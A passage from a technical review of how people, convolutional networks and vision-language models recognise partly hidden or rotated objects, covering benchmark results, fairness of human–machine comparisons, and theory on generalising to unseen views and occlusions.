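where the weights W store the features of the whole objects and the function s keeps each value within fixed limits. The features of a whole object stay the same from step to step. Those of a partly visible object gradually change, ideally until they match those of a similar whole object.

This raised AlexNet's accuracy significantly, to 57%, without training on any partly visible objects. Feeding in the mask after two steps reduced accuracy to 37%, much as masks reduced it for people. Tang and colleagues call the model a proof of principle and acknowledge that some feedforward network might do equally well. Any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a feedforward network with one layer per step.

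### Vehicles behind real objects

In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested whether this remedy also works when real objects cover the target. They used 500 pictures of an aeroplane, bicycle, bus, car or motorbike partly covered by two to four unrelated objects, such as animals or furniture. In 77% of the pictures, 60–80% of the vehicle was hidden. They trained the networks only on pictures of uncovered vehicles.

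| Observer | No occlusion | Extreme occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 93.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues' part-based network | 92.9% | 67.0% |
| VGG16 | 94.7% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 54.0% |
| AlexNet | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| AlexNet with a Hopfield network | 77.7% | 46.0% |

The human score is too high. The 25 participants typed the name of each object without knowing that there were only five possible answers. The researchers then discarded 5,359 of about 24,700 usable answers because they fitted none of the five categories or more than one. The networks had to choose one of the five every time, so none of their answers could be discarded for these reasons. Counting all the discarded answers as errors would lower the human score to 73% and shrink people's lead over VGG16 from 31 points to 10. That correction is probably too harsh, since someone who typed "vehicle" might have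 chosen correctly from a list. People also had unlimited time and a red box around the object they had to name.

The Hopfield network raised AlexNet's accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% on pictures with blank masks, roughly reproducing the gain that Tang and colleagues had found, but lowered it from 48.6% to 46.0% on pictures with real occluders. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the real occluders' own features made it hard for the network to recover the right object. The network may also have been too small, since a Hopfield network with 4,096 units can store only about 600 patterns.

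Kassaw and colleagues criticise the comparison by Zhu and colleagues for its small test set, its restriction to vehicles and its old networks. In their own test, a transformer from 2021 scored within three points of people on clear images with severe natural occlusion. The large gap in the earlier comparison was therefore mostly due to the networks of that time.

### Why people need more time

A longer look may help people recognize an object because the brain accumulates evidence. Its signals are noisy, and coarse and fine details reach the visual areas at different times, so the result becomes more reliable with more viewing time. Recurrent processing within the visual areas could also help by grouping scattered features or filling in missing ones. People may also move their eyes and examine the object part by part.

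Eye movements can't explain most of the improvement. Accuracy on rotated objects rose from 70% to 88% between 40 and 150 milliseconds, before exchanges with the brain areas that guide the eyes are thought to begin. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the pictures disappeared after at most 150 milliseconds, so later eye movements couldn't help. People still recognised most partly visible objects as long as no mask followed.

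Eye movements may account for some of the further rise from 88% to 99% when Ollikka and colleagues removed the time limit. However, people were also seeing the pictures for the second time, with no mask and with both labels on the screen from the start. Any of these differences could have helped, although the researchers expected little benefit from the earlier viewing.

The timing fits recurrent processing better. The review *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* cites evidence that this processing involves the visual areas within as little as 100 milliseconds. *Beyond core object recognition* combines magnetic recordings of brain activity with masking and network models, and concludes that recurrent processing plays a major role in recognising occluded objects.

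These findings don't rule out the accumulation of evidence, because a mask would interrupt that too. Ollikka and colleagues note that the brain may accumulate evidence through recurrent circuits. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* (Kang, Midler and colleagues, 2026) adds that late brain responses and the effects of masks show that recognition continues over time but don't prove that it is recurrent.

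### Whether recurrence helps networks

Kang and colleagues trained 23 network designs on small pictures of two items of clothing or bags, with the front one hiding 50% to 75% of the back one. With the same number of layers, recurrent networks did better than feedforward ones. But a feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers did nearly as well as the best recurrent network, which ran for ten steps. The number of successive computations mattered most, whether they came from extra layers or repeated steps.

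Kang and colleagues found that recurrent networks recognised the back object better when they had to name the front one first than when they had to name only the back one. Reversing the order removed the advantage. They call this "explaining away", because once a network has identified the occluder, it can attribute the odd features to it. Feedforward networks also benefited when they had to name the front object at an earlier layer, so the effect doesn't strictly require recurrence.

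To look for the same effect in people, researchers briefly showed participants either the occluder or an unrelated object before each picture of two overlapping objects. After seeing the occluder, participants named the back object slightly faster and were correct 76.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% after seeing the unrelated object. The preview may have helped simply because participants knew which object to ignore. Only 41 of the 182 online participants passed the quality checks, so the results come from an unusually attentive group.

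In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) tested recurrence without training the networks on occluded objects. They compared 15 networks with 218 people, who saw each picture for 50 milliseconds, with or without a mask. The pictures showed eight kinds of object, including cats and fire hydrants, that were covered by black blobs or a screen with holes, had parts deleted, or were distorted in other ways. People averaged 89% accuracy. As in earlier work, masks reduced human accuracy on the hard pictures but not significantly on the easy ones.

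Larger networks were more accurate, and once Maniquet and colleagues took size into account, recurrence made no significant difference. The most accurate was VGG16, a purely feedforward network from 2014. Among recurrent networks, but not feedforward ones, larger networks matched people's confusions between categories less closely than smaller ones did. The researchers conclude that recurrence, as they implemented it, works much like extra layers. More elaborate forms of recurrence might still help.

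People had a particular advantage when many small blobs covered 80% of the object. This agrees with Kassaw and colleagues' earlier finding that diffuse occlusion is especially hard for networks.

### What makes a comparison fair

How long people should see each image depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. A feedforward network always makes one pass, so the closest human equivalent is seeing a picture briefly before it is masked. But if the aim is to measure how close a network comes to recognising everything people can, people need as much time as they want. Ollikka and colleagues point out that a well-known 2021 comparison, in which networks nearly matched people on many distorted images, gave people only 200 milliseconds. That result doesn't mean the networks would match people who had longer to look.

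Answer options also affect the comparison. Someone who can't identify a rotated stretcher may recognise it after reading the options "stretcher" and "matchstick" and thinking again. A vision-language model receives the labels with the picture and can perhaps use them in a similar way, but an image classifier can't reconsider the picture using the labels. Two-way choices may therefore favour people and vision-language models over image classifiers.

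Experience is the hardest condition to equalise between people and networks. Tang and colleagues trained their classifiers only on whole objects and argued that training on occluded ones would be unfair, but people have spent their lives looking at partly hidden objects. To address this, they taught people to sort unfamiliar shapes into categories, and people could still do so when much of each shape was missing. This rules out earlier practice with those particular shapes as the explanation, but not a general skill learned from years of seeing partly hidden objects. Networks can also have an advantage if their training data included the test objects.

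People's lead over networks is smaller in more recent comparisons, at least on some tasks. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tested 19 people and 58 networks on photographs with six artificial distortions. One distortion covered the photograph with overlapping shapes, and another added stickers cut from other images. People looked at each photograph for 2.5 seconds, chose one of 16 categories and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The best networks matched or beat the best people.

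This test is fairer than one with a 200-millisecond limit, but it doesn't settle the question for occlusion, because the other four distortions, such as mosaics and checkerboards of light and dark, don't place a separate object in front of the main one. The photographs also came from ImageNet's validation set, and many of the networks had trained on other ImageNet photographs. In *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models* (2025), by contrast, a network fell far behind people at recognizing objects shown as clouds of points when 30% or fewer of the points remained, though it came close when more remained.

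*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) compared people and neural networks at recognizing objects from different viewpoints. Each trial showed two pictures of the same object from different angles and one of a different object, and the task was to pick the odd one out. The objects included chairs, cars and abstract shapes. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100% is perfect, more than 300 people averaged 78.9% and a network called VGGT averaged 83.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2, which supplies VGGT's image features, scored 28.5%.

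VGGT had learned to predict depth and camera position from sets of pictures showing the same scene from different viewpoints. It had no training on the odd-one-out task. The researchers ran it on each pair of pictures and took the odd one out to be the picture with the least certain depth predictions across its pairs.

VGGT also needed more layers to solve the problems that took people longer. Average human response times rose from about 3.2 seconds for problems VGGT solved in early layers to 4.2 seconds for those it solved in late layers. People move their eyes between the pictures, while VGGT processes each pair in a single pass, so Bonnen and colleagues caution that this pattern may only mean that the same problems are hard for both.

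VGGT's success shows that a feedforward network can match people at comparing shapes across viewpoints. But the task doesn't require naming the object, so a network could tell that two pictures show the same chair without being able to identify it as a chair. Ollikka and colleagues instead tested whether observers could name an object from a single unusual view.

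## Question-and-answer tests of vision-language models

A vision-language model passes features of a picture to a language model, which writes answers to questions about the picture. Researchers can therefore ask about things a standard classifier or detector cannot report, such as which way a chair faces, what the covered half of a sign looks like, or how many cups are behind a box.

Wrong answers are harder to interpret. If a model miscounts a row of cups partly hidden behind a box, it may have overlooked some visible cups, continued the row incorrectly behind the box, or misunderstood whether to count the hidden cups. A single score combines these errors in perception, reasoning and understanding the question. The most informative tests therefore add a control, such as asking the same question about a picture with no cups hidden, or without a picture.

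### Naming an object and inferring what is hidden

A model can name a partly hidden object if there is enough visible evidence to choose a label, such as a cat's head above a fence. To say how many kittens are behind the fence, it has to rely on other clues, because no pixel shows them. *SceneFunRI* (2026) similarly distinguishes between objects that are partly visible, objects that are out of sight but indicated by something else in the picture, and objects for which the picture has no such cue.

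Some hidden quantities can't be inferred. *Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds* (2026) raises the problem that an unseen region may contain one more object, which would change the correct count. For example, a box that covers part of a random pile of coins may hide more coins or none. A fair test of inference needs pictures in which the visible part determines the answer.

### Counting behind a black box

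In *CAPTURE*, Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) met this condition with regular patterns. They used 924 photographs of objects in rows, grids or circles, and made 1,250 simple drawings of dots or squares. They compared how well models counted with and without a black box over some of the objects. In the average photograph, the box hid 14 of 61 objects. They told the models to assume that the pattern continued behind the box and to include the hidden objects in the total. For a photograph of 19 bottle caps, GPT-4o counted 18 visible caps, added 5 for the box and answered 23.

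If y is the true count and ŷ the model's answer, the error for one picture is

100 · |y − ŷ| / (y + ŷ).

The bottle-cap answer has an error of 4/42, or 9.5%. An answer of zero scores 100%, as does a reply with no usable number. The average errors were as follows (lower is better):

| Observer | Photographs, uncovered | Photographs, covered | Drawings, uncovered | Drawings, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
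| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 14.8% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0% | 29.3% | 6.6% | 11.7% |
| Molmo | 25.9% | 32.5% | 8.4% | 17.7% |
| InternVL2 | 26.2% | 32.9% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| People | not tested | 3.8% | not tested | 0.9% |

The human scores come from three students and 100 occluded images of each kind. Every model did worse when a box covered part of the image, but most of the error on photographs was present even without the box. The models were poor at counting even visible objects.

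The small rise in GPT-4o's error on photographs overstates its ability to infer hidden objects. In a photograph with average numbers of visible and hidden objects, counting the 47 visible ones perfectly and ignoring the box would give an error of about 13%, slightly less than GPT-4o's. CountGD, a program trained only to count visible objects, in effect did this. On the 149 photographs it had not seen in training, its error rose from 3.2% to 10.3% when the box was added, still lower than that of all four vision-language models. When Pothiraj and colleagues asked for only the number of hidden objects, the error was 26% for GPT-4o, 33% for Qwen2-VL, 76% for InternVL2 and 97% for Molmo.

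One experiment tried to separate sight from reasoning by giving GPT-4o the positions of the visible objects as text. Its error on covered photographs fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, and then to 2.9% when it was also given the positions of the hidden objects. Mistakes in locating the visible objects therefore account for roughly 6 points of the error, mistakes in working out the hidden ones for another 6, and mistakes in counting a written list for the rest. This split is approximate, since a list of coordinates may also make the pattern easier to recognise.

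The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. The researchers tried ten prompts per model, kept the best, and found that requiring a fixed answer format made the models count worse. Asking again whenever Molmo gave no usable number cut its error on covered photographs from 32.5% to 28.2%.

All four models date from 2024, so these scores are out of date. The test is also narrow. Arib, Akter and colleagues (2025), who trained a program to estimate hidden objects, point out in *Beyond Visible Evidence* that continuing a regular pattern may work less well in natural scenes, where objects are rarely in neat rows.

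### Five questions about occlusion

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, tested a wider range of abilities with O-Bench, a set of 4,588 multiple-choice questions about 1,365 pictures. They took photographs in which the target object was fully visible, used an image generator to draw a second object, and placed it in the scene, often in front of the target. Because they had the original photograph, they knew exactly what the new object hid. Two rounds of manual checks removed pictures that looked unnatural or in which the target was too heavily covered to recognise.

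They tested 22 models. The best was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Question type | Example | Guessing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one named object cover another? | Does the sailboat partly cover the building? | 50% | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| Is the object partly covered? | Is the bottle partly covered? | 50% | 76.7% | 96.7% |
| What does the whole object look like? | Choose among four similar descriptions of a sign | 25% | 66.3% | 91.3% |
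| What follows from the whole object? | How many tyres does the truck have? | 25% | 51.1% | 84.0% |
| How much of the object is hidden? | Choose a range, such as 10–15% of a van | 25% | 32.5% | 79.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 62.2% across the five types, GPT-4.1 53.7%, Claude 4 Opus 51.2% and people 89.6%. The human figure is rough because it comes from three volunteers who each answered a different set of 500 questions.

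Guessing made the simpler questions look easier than they were. For an accuracy a and a guessing rate c, the earlier correction for guessing is (a − c)/(1 − c). Gemini 2.5 Pro's corrected accuracy is 53% for noticing that an object was covered and 55% for describing the whole object. The corresponding figures for people are 93% and 88%. Gemini therefore had about as much trouble noticing the occlusion as describing the whole object.

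Many models tended to answer that nothing was hidden. Half of them answered "no" about the bottle, although something covered part of it. They may have missed the overlap, or they may have detected a slight overlap but not classified it as partial occlusion. The same tendency appeared in estimates of how much was hidden, where 61% of the open models' errors were underestimates.

Averaged over all the models, the accuracy of descriptions fell from 57% when less than a fifth of the object was hidden to 37% when at least two-fifths was. Liu and colleagues compared three models with and without lengthy reasoning before answering, and reasoning raised the accuracy of each by about 5 percentage points. Larger models were more accurate up to a point, but InternVL3 with 78 billion weights did no better than the version with 38 billion.

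### Several views of one scene

An object hidden from one position is often visible from another, so a model with two photographs of a room can sometimes see what it would otherwise have to infer. It then has to match objects between the two pictures. In October 2026, Suhas, Das and colleagues tested this in *OneScene-Bench* with 1,300 questions about pairs of photographs of real scenes.

In 700 of the questions, the model had to count the distinct objects of some kind, such as chairs. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets of chairs visible in the two photographs, the right answer is

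|S₁| + |S₂| − |S₁ ∩ S₂|,

where the last term counts the chairs that appear in both. Suppose one photograph shows three chairs and the other two, with one chair in common. There are four chairs. Taking the larger count gives three, and adding the counts gives five. When both photographs show the same chairs, or one shows all of them, the larger count is already correct and a model doesn't need to match anything.

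Another 300 questions tested whether a model can infer what should be visible from another viewpoint. The researchers used an image generator to add something to one photograph in a pair. The two pictures contradict each other only if the other camera should also have seen that spot. The last 300 questions tested whether a model can identify which of two objects was closer to a third.

| Model | Count, same objects in both | Count, one view shows all | Count, each view has extras | Which object is closer? | Are the views compatible? |
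|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% | 89.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 69.3% | 38.5% | 92.7% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.0% | 70.7% | 34.0% | 85.3% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 52.3% | 28.5% | 73.0% | 47.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 43.3% | 18.5% | 75.0% | 55.3% |

All 12 models in the study counted much worse when each view had extra objects. Four open models also counted the objects in each photograph separately. When both views had extras, these models' count for the two photographs together matched the larger of the separate counts in 34% to 62% of cases and the sum in 4.5% to 18%, so they often seem to have relied on one photograph.

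Differences in how often the models could guess correctly explain part of the drop. Without pictures, Qwen3-VL got 37.5% of the counts right when both views showed the same objects, but only 7% when each view had extra objects. If these are its guessing rates, the correction used above lowers its score from 70% to 52% in the first case and from 34% to 29% in the second. The drop between the two cases is then smaller but still large. For InternVL3.5, the corrected figures are 53% and 13%.

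No model did much better than chance at judging whether the two views were compatible, and two models called every pair compatible. The good scores for distance, where guessing would score 50%, show that the models could use the photographs for some spatial questions. Kimi-VL had the only very low distance score, 15.7%, because it often named the third object instead of following the instruction to choose between the other two.

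### Rotated objects and changed viewpoints

Some vision-language models from 2024 already named rotated objects almost as well as people did when they had two labels to choose from. Recent tests mostly ask for more than a name. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, used photographs of 73 products on a turntable. They asked 12 models about turns around the vertical axis, and the newest model was GPT-5.4:

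| Question | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 97.9% | 100% |
| Which picture shows a given side, such as the front? | 75.9% | 100% |
| Was the turn small, medium or large? | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Which picture shows the object after a given turn? | 37.5% | 87.2% |
| Which of nine angles did it turn by? | 34.6% | 56.5% |

Guessing would score 33% on the size of the turn and 11% on the exact angle. Three open models that the researchers examined closely chose 0, 90 or 180 degrees for at least 92% of their exact-angle answers, and for even more when there was no picture. They had apparently learned which angles people usually mention. When people made mistakes, they mostly confused neighbouring angles, such as 30 and 45 degrees.

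Poor visual perception explains only part of this. For each of the three models, a simple classifier trained on the features used to produce the model's answer predicted the size of the turn more accurately than the model did. As in the probing experiments on handwritten characters and hand poses, the features contained information that the models' answers did not reflect.

*4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) tests recognition of a whole landscape from different camera positions. It is based on a clinical test of spatial memory. The observer sees a computer-generated scene with four peaks, then picks the same place from four pictures, all with new colours and textures. GPT-5.6 Luna chose correctly every time when the camera stayed in place, but only 31% of the time when it moved by 45 degrees or more, compared with 25% for guessing. A human observer's score fell from 100% to 82%.

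The result depended heavily on how closely the wrong answers resembled the correct one. When Frey replaced them with landscapes whose peaks were arranged more differently, Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 39% to 85% on the moved views and GPT-5.6 Luna from 31% to 55%. These models evidently retained some rough information about the layout. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B stayed below chance under all six instructions Frey tried, including one to imagine the scene from above, so wording doesn't explain its failure.

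Models also do worse when the picture itself is upside down. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, asked nine open models multiple-choice questions about distorted pictures. On MMBench, a general test of picture understanding, flipping the picture from top to bottom hurt performance more than 39 of 42 severe distortions, including three kinds of mask that hid part of the picture. This is only indirect evidence about object recognition, because a flip also makes writing hard to read and can change the correct answer to a question about what is above what. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) reports that nine open models did poorly on a related task, predicting what a picture would appear to show after a half turn.

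### Easy questions asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tests the newest models. It has 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with pictures. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

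A model that is right on 5 of its 6 tries has a single-try accuracy of 83%. The chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is much lower:

C(5,4) / C(6,4) = 5/15 ≈ 33%,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues multiply this chance over the four questions in a family, so a model has to be right 16 times in a row.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 98% and 92%. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions.

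Four people tried one question from each family without tools and got 91% right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. The researchers did not test whether the people would answer consistently. They kept only questions that at least one model had failed and at least three of the four people had solved, so the scores don't measure how people and models compare on everyday pictures.

Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). More reasoning did little to prevent them. On the strict measure, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort setting from low to high improved its score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55% to 98%, but on vision questions only from 67% to 70%.

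Occlusion was present in 16% of the cases where a model failed a question, though it didn't necessarily cause the error. These cases involved objects that were partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over, such as keys bunched on a ring. An AI model assigned the labels, and a second one arrived at the same share. The 16% can't be compared directly with the 73%, which counts individual wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues give no share for unusual viewpoints. The category of position and direction can't be used instead, since it also covers tasks such as following a drawn arrow.

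### Which ability is weak now

Models are worse at inferring hidden quantity or layout than at naming partly hidden objects. On clear photographs with severe occlusion, a classifier from 2021 came within three points of people at naming objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 33 points behind people on questions that required reasoning about the whole of a partly hidden object, and GPT-5.4 was 50 points behind at choosing how an object would look after being rotated. Counting the keys on the ring falls between these two abilities, because a model can count the keys from their visible parts but has to tell them apart first.

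It is less certain how much of this weakness remains in the strongest models. The tests of hidden quantity include no models newer than 2025, and newer models are clearly better than those used in the viewpoint tests. On a single try, GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 97.8% of the questions from Kelly and colleagues, compared with 84.5% for GPT-5.5 and 75.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-5.5's score is somewhat too low because the questions were selected partly based on its failures, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not used in the selection, still scored only 87.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore probably be better than its predecessors at counting chairs across two photographs, but most of these questions use a single picture, so its high score doesn't show how much better.

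## Theory and training experiments on unseen views and occlusions

More training photographs can fix these failures only if the number of views and occlusions they have to cover is manageable. Yuille and Liu argue that it isn't, at least for unrestricted scenes. They describe a graphics program that draws a single object and has 13 settings, including the camera's position, the lighting and the object's texture. If each setting can take 1,000 values, the program can draw 1,000^13 = 10^39 different images, while a person who takes in 30 images a second sees about 10^9 a year.

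Assuming a thousand values per setting exaggerates the problem, because turning a camera by a thousandth of a circle hardly changes the picture. But even ten values per setting give 10^13 images, more than a hundred times as many as a person sees in 80 years.

The count of occlusion patterns from Wang and colleagues follows the same logic. With P parts, each either visible or behind one of N occluders, the number of patterns is

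(N + 1)^P.

With ten parts, doubling the number of occluders from ten to 20 raises the total from about 26 billion to 21^10, or about 1.7 × 10^13. One more part would multiply the total by 21. (The paper prints the count as O(P^N), which has the parts and the occluders the wrong way round.)

This count assumes that each part is hidden independently, but a real occluder usually covers neighbouring parts together. If the ten parts lay in a row and a single occluder hid an unbroken run of them, there would be only 55 possible runs, or 1,100 patterns with 20 possible occluders. The number again grows quickly with several occluders at once, or with a diffuse one such as a fence.

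Yuille and Liu concluded that the set of possible images is so large that a random sample is too sparse to train a network or reveal its rare errors. They made an exception for tasks with little variety, such as reading medical scans, where the pancreas is always close to the duodenum. People, though, manage after seeing a tiny fraction of the possible images. So a network can't learn by covering every case, but it might still learn something more general. Yuille and Liu suspected that deep networks mostly interpolate between patterns they have seen, and left open whether they could learn features that separate one visual property from another.

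### Learning the factors separately

A network that learned each of the 13 settings separately would need to learn only about 13,000 values (13 × 1,000), not 10^39 combinations. For the object with ten parts and 20 occluders, it would need to learn 210 states (10 × 21).

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, give a condition under which this works. Suppose a network represents each picture by adding one vector for the object and another for the view. A chair from the front is c + f, a chair from the side is c + s, and a table from the front is t + f. The representation of a table from the side then follows from the other three:

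t + s = (t + f) + (c + s) − (c + f).

They prove that if the features add up in this way and the vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to get all the others right. With ten objects and ten views, the classifier would need 20 of the 100 combinations.

The proof assumes additive features, so the researchers also tested whether networks learn them. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on simple images that combined two properties, such as a digit and its colour. When each property had three values and training included two combinations per value, the network was nearly perfect on the combinations it had seen, but its accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78% on the unseen ones.

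When Uselis and colleagues quadrupled the training data without adding new combinations, accuracy still dropped by 60% to 80% on unseen ones. The design of the test helps explain the drop, because each value appeared in only one combination. If every 3 is red and every 5 is green, the network can't learn which property is the digit, however many such pictures it is trained on.

Training on more of the possible combinations helped. With less than a tenth of them in the training data, the networks did no better than guessing on the rest. With more than three-quarters, accuracy on unseen combinations rose above 90% on most of the datasets, and the features became nearly additive only at this level. These figures favour the networks, because the researchers used the unseen combinations to choose the best version of each network.

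Two combinations per value are enough for a network that already has the right features, but a network trained from scratch needed most of the combinations to learn them. Pretraining provides part of this structure. With features from CLIP or DINOv2 and two combinations per value, Uselis and colleagues identified some properties with more than 90% accuracy, but not others. None of their tests varied occlusion. Occlusion may be harder to learn separately from other properties, because an occluder can change the features of the parts next to it, as the experiments with pasted elephants suggest.

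### Classes seen in only some rotations

In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) ask whether a network that sees some classes in every rotation learns that rotation does not change the class, and applies this to classes it has seen in only some rotations. They introduce the question with the example of a child who handles a few toys from every side but sees a wardrobe from only a few sides.

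They tested this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by rotating every image in equal steps around the full circle. They trained networks on all of these images except the upright ones of a single digit, such as 5, and then tested the networks on upright 5s. They repeated the experiment with each of the other digits.

With eight angles spaced 45 degrees apart, a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer all did well on new images in poses they had been trained on. All three did much worse on the missing pose, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. Accuracy improved gradually as the researchers added angles, until the networks succeeded.

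To explain this, Perin and Deny use kernel regression, a method that predicts labels from similarities. A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that gives the similarity of two pictures. The prediction for a new picture x is

f(x) = α_1 · k(x, x_1) + … + α_n · k(x, x_n),

where x_1 to x_n are the training pictures and the weights α make f reproduce their labels exactly. Under certain assumptions, a network with infinitely wide layers makes the same predictions as kernel regression once it has been trained. The network's design determines the kernel, and training leaves it unchanged.

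The simplest case has two objects, one labelled +1 and the other −1, each pictured in N rotations. Pictures of the two objects alternate around a circle, so the labels alternate too, and the similarity of two pictures depends only on how many steps apart they are. The matrix of these similarities, K, has eigenvectors that are waves around the circle. K multiplies each wave by a factor, its eigenvalue. The alternating labels are the wave with the highest frequency, whose eigenvalue is λ_N.

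Now leave out one picture and predict its label from the others. A standard result for kernel regression gives the error at picture i as (K⁻¹y)_i / (K⁻¹)_ii, where y is the list of labels. Since y is itself the highest-frequency wave, K⁻¹y is just y/λ_N. Every diagonal entry of K⁻¹ equals the mean of the inverse eigenvalues, written ⟨λ⁻¹⟩. The size of the error is therefore

ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩.

The prediction for a missing +1 picture is 1 − ε. It has the right sign if ε is below 1.

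### A case with four pictures

With two rotations of each object, half a turn apart, the first row of K is (1, a, b, a), where a is the similarity between neighbouring pictures, which show different objects, and b is the similarity between the two pictures of the same object. The four eigenvalues are 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice) and λ_N = 1 − 2a + b.

If a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the eigenvalues are 2.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. Their inverses are 0.38, 1.67, 1.67 and 5, with a mean of 2.18. The error is 5 / 2.18 = 2.29, so the prediction for a missing +1 picture is −1.29, which is wrong. Changing the similarities changes the result:

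| Similarity to the other object (a) | Similarity to the same object after a half turn (b) | Error | Prediction (correct label +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.29 | −1.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.26 | +0.74 |

In the first row, the missing picture looks more like the other object than like its own object upside down. Perin and Deny give the realistic example of an upside-down 4, which may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. In the second row, the two objects look very different, and in the third, rotation hardly changes how they look, as with the letter o. Each of these changes makes the prediction correct.

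The prediction can be wrong even when a is smaller than b, because the missing picture has two neighbours showing the other object and only one other picture shows its own object. With b fixed at 0.4, the prediction is wrong until a falls below about 0.31.

The training data include the −1 object in both rotations, which shows that rotating it does not change its label. Kernel regression cannot apply that fact to the +1 object. It uses the two pictures of the −1 object only as examples of the −1 class, and when a is large they shift the prediction toward −1.

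More angles help for the same reason that greater similarity does. When the rotations are close together, the missing picture has near neighbours that show the same object. In the formula, many eigenvalues become very small, so the mean of their inverses grows and the error shrinks. The improvement is gradual, with no point at which the method suddenly learns to ignore rotation.

A learner that depends on near neighbours has to see views at close intervals, and each additional kind of change multiplies the number of views it needs. If covering one rotation takes 36 angles, covering three rotations and a range of sizes at the same density takes 36^4, or about 1.7 million, views of every object.

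### When the theory holds

Real digits don't alternate evenly around a circle, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarities to fit this pattern. For fully connected networks, the error calculated this way closely tracked the exact result of kernel regression and roughly matched the behaviour of ordinary networks with finite layers. In a test with all ten digits and 13 examples of each, the predicted accuracy rose with the number of angles much as a trained network's did.

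Networks can generalise perfectly to a change that their design ignores. Some convolutional networks average each feature map over the whole image before they classify it. If a digit moves sideways and the image wraps around at its edges, the averages stay the same, so all shifted pictures of one digit have a similarity of 1. In the four-picture case, b = 1 makes two eigenvalues zero, so their inverses are infinite and the error is zero. Perin and Deny confirmed that such a network handled shifts it had never seen for a particular digit.

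The same network also made surprisingly few errors on rotated digits, although its design doesn't make it insensitive to rotation. The formula was less accurate here. Perin and Deny suggest that the network detects local features that stay the same when a digit is rotated, but they can't fully explain the result. Their theory explains the failures of simple networks better than it explains this result.

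The strict result requires infinitely wide layers and a kernel that stays fixed during training. In practice, networks can change their features as they learn, and Perin and Deny say they can't rule out that such networks learn to generalise across rotations. They also considered only supervised training, in which every picture has a label, and tested only digits rotated or shifted within the picture. They expect rotations in depth to be no easier, since networks already struggle with rotations within the picture, but they didn't test this.

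The formula doesn't cover occlusion. It relies on a cycle of reversible changes, such as eight 45-degree turns that bring a digit back to its starting position, and occlusion can't be undone in this way.

### Unseen combinations of category and viewpoint

Training experiments give more hopeful results. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) arranged pictures in a grid with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. They set aside one square in every row and column for testing, then trained convolutional networks on pictures from some of the others. A network might see one car model only from the front and another only from the side, then have to recognise the first from the side.

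One of their datasets contained photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle on a turntable, seen from six directions. Another contained rendered street scenes with five car models, seen from five ranges of directions, each 18 degrees wide. The networks had to predict both the category and the viewpoint.

The researchers increased the number of combinations in the training set while keeping the total number of pictures fixed. For the toy vehicles, the total was 70,000, so going from 18 combinations to 30 reduced the number of pictures per combination from about 3,900 to 2,300. Accuracy on familiar combinations, which is all an ordinary test measures, fell somewhat because the task had become more varied, but accuracy on unseen combinations rose substantially.

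Training on more squares also tends to show the network a view closer to the missing one. Madan and colleagues tested whether this explained the improvement by starting with the closest viewpoints and adding increasingly distant ones. Accuracy on the unseen combinations still rose, so closeness alone doesn't explain it. The benefit also extended to car views between the side and the back, even though training covered only views between the front and the side.

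Separate networks for category and viewpoint generalised much better than a single network that learned both. Size didn't explain the difference, since separate networks with one-eighth as many neurons still did better than an enlarged shared one. On familiar combinations of category and viewpoint, the shared network did equally well or slightly better.

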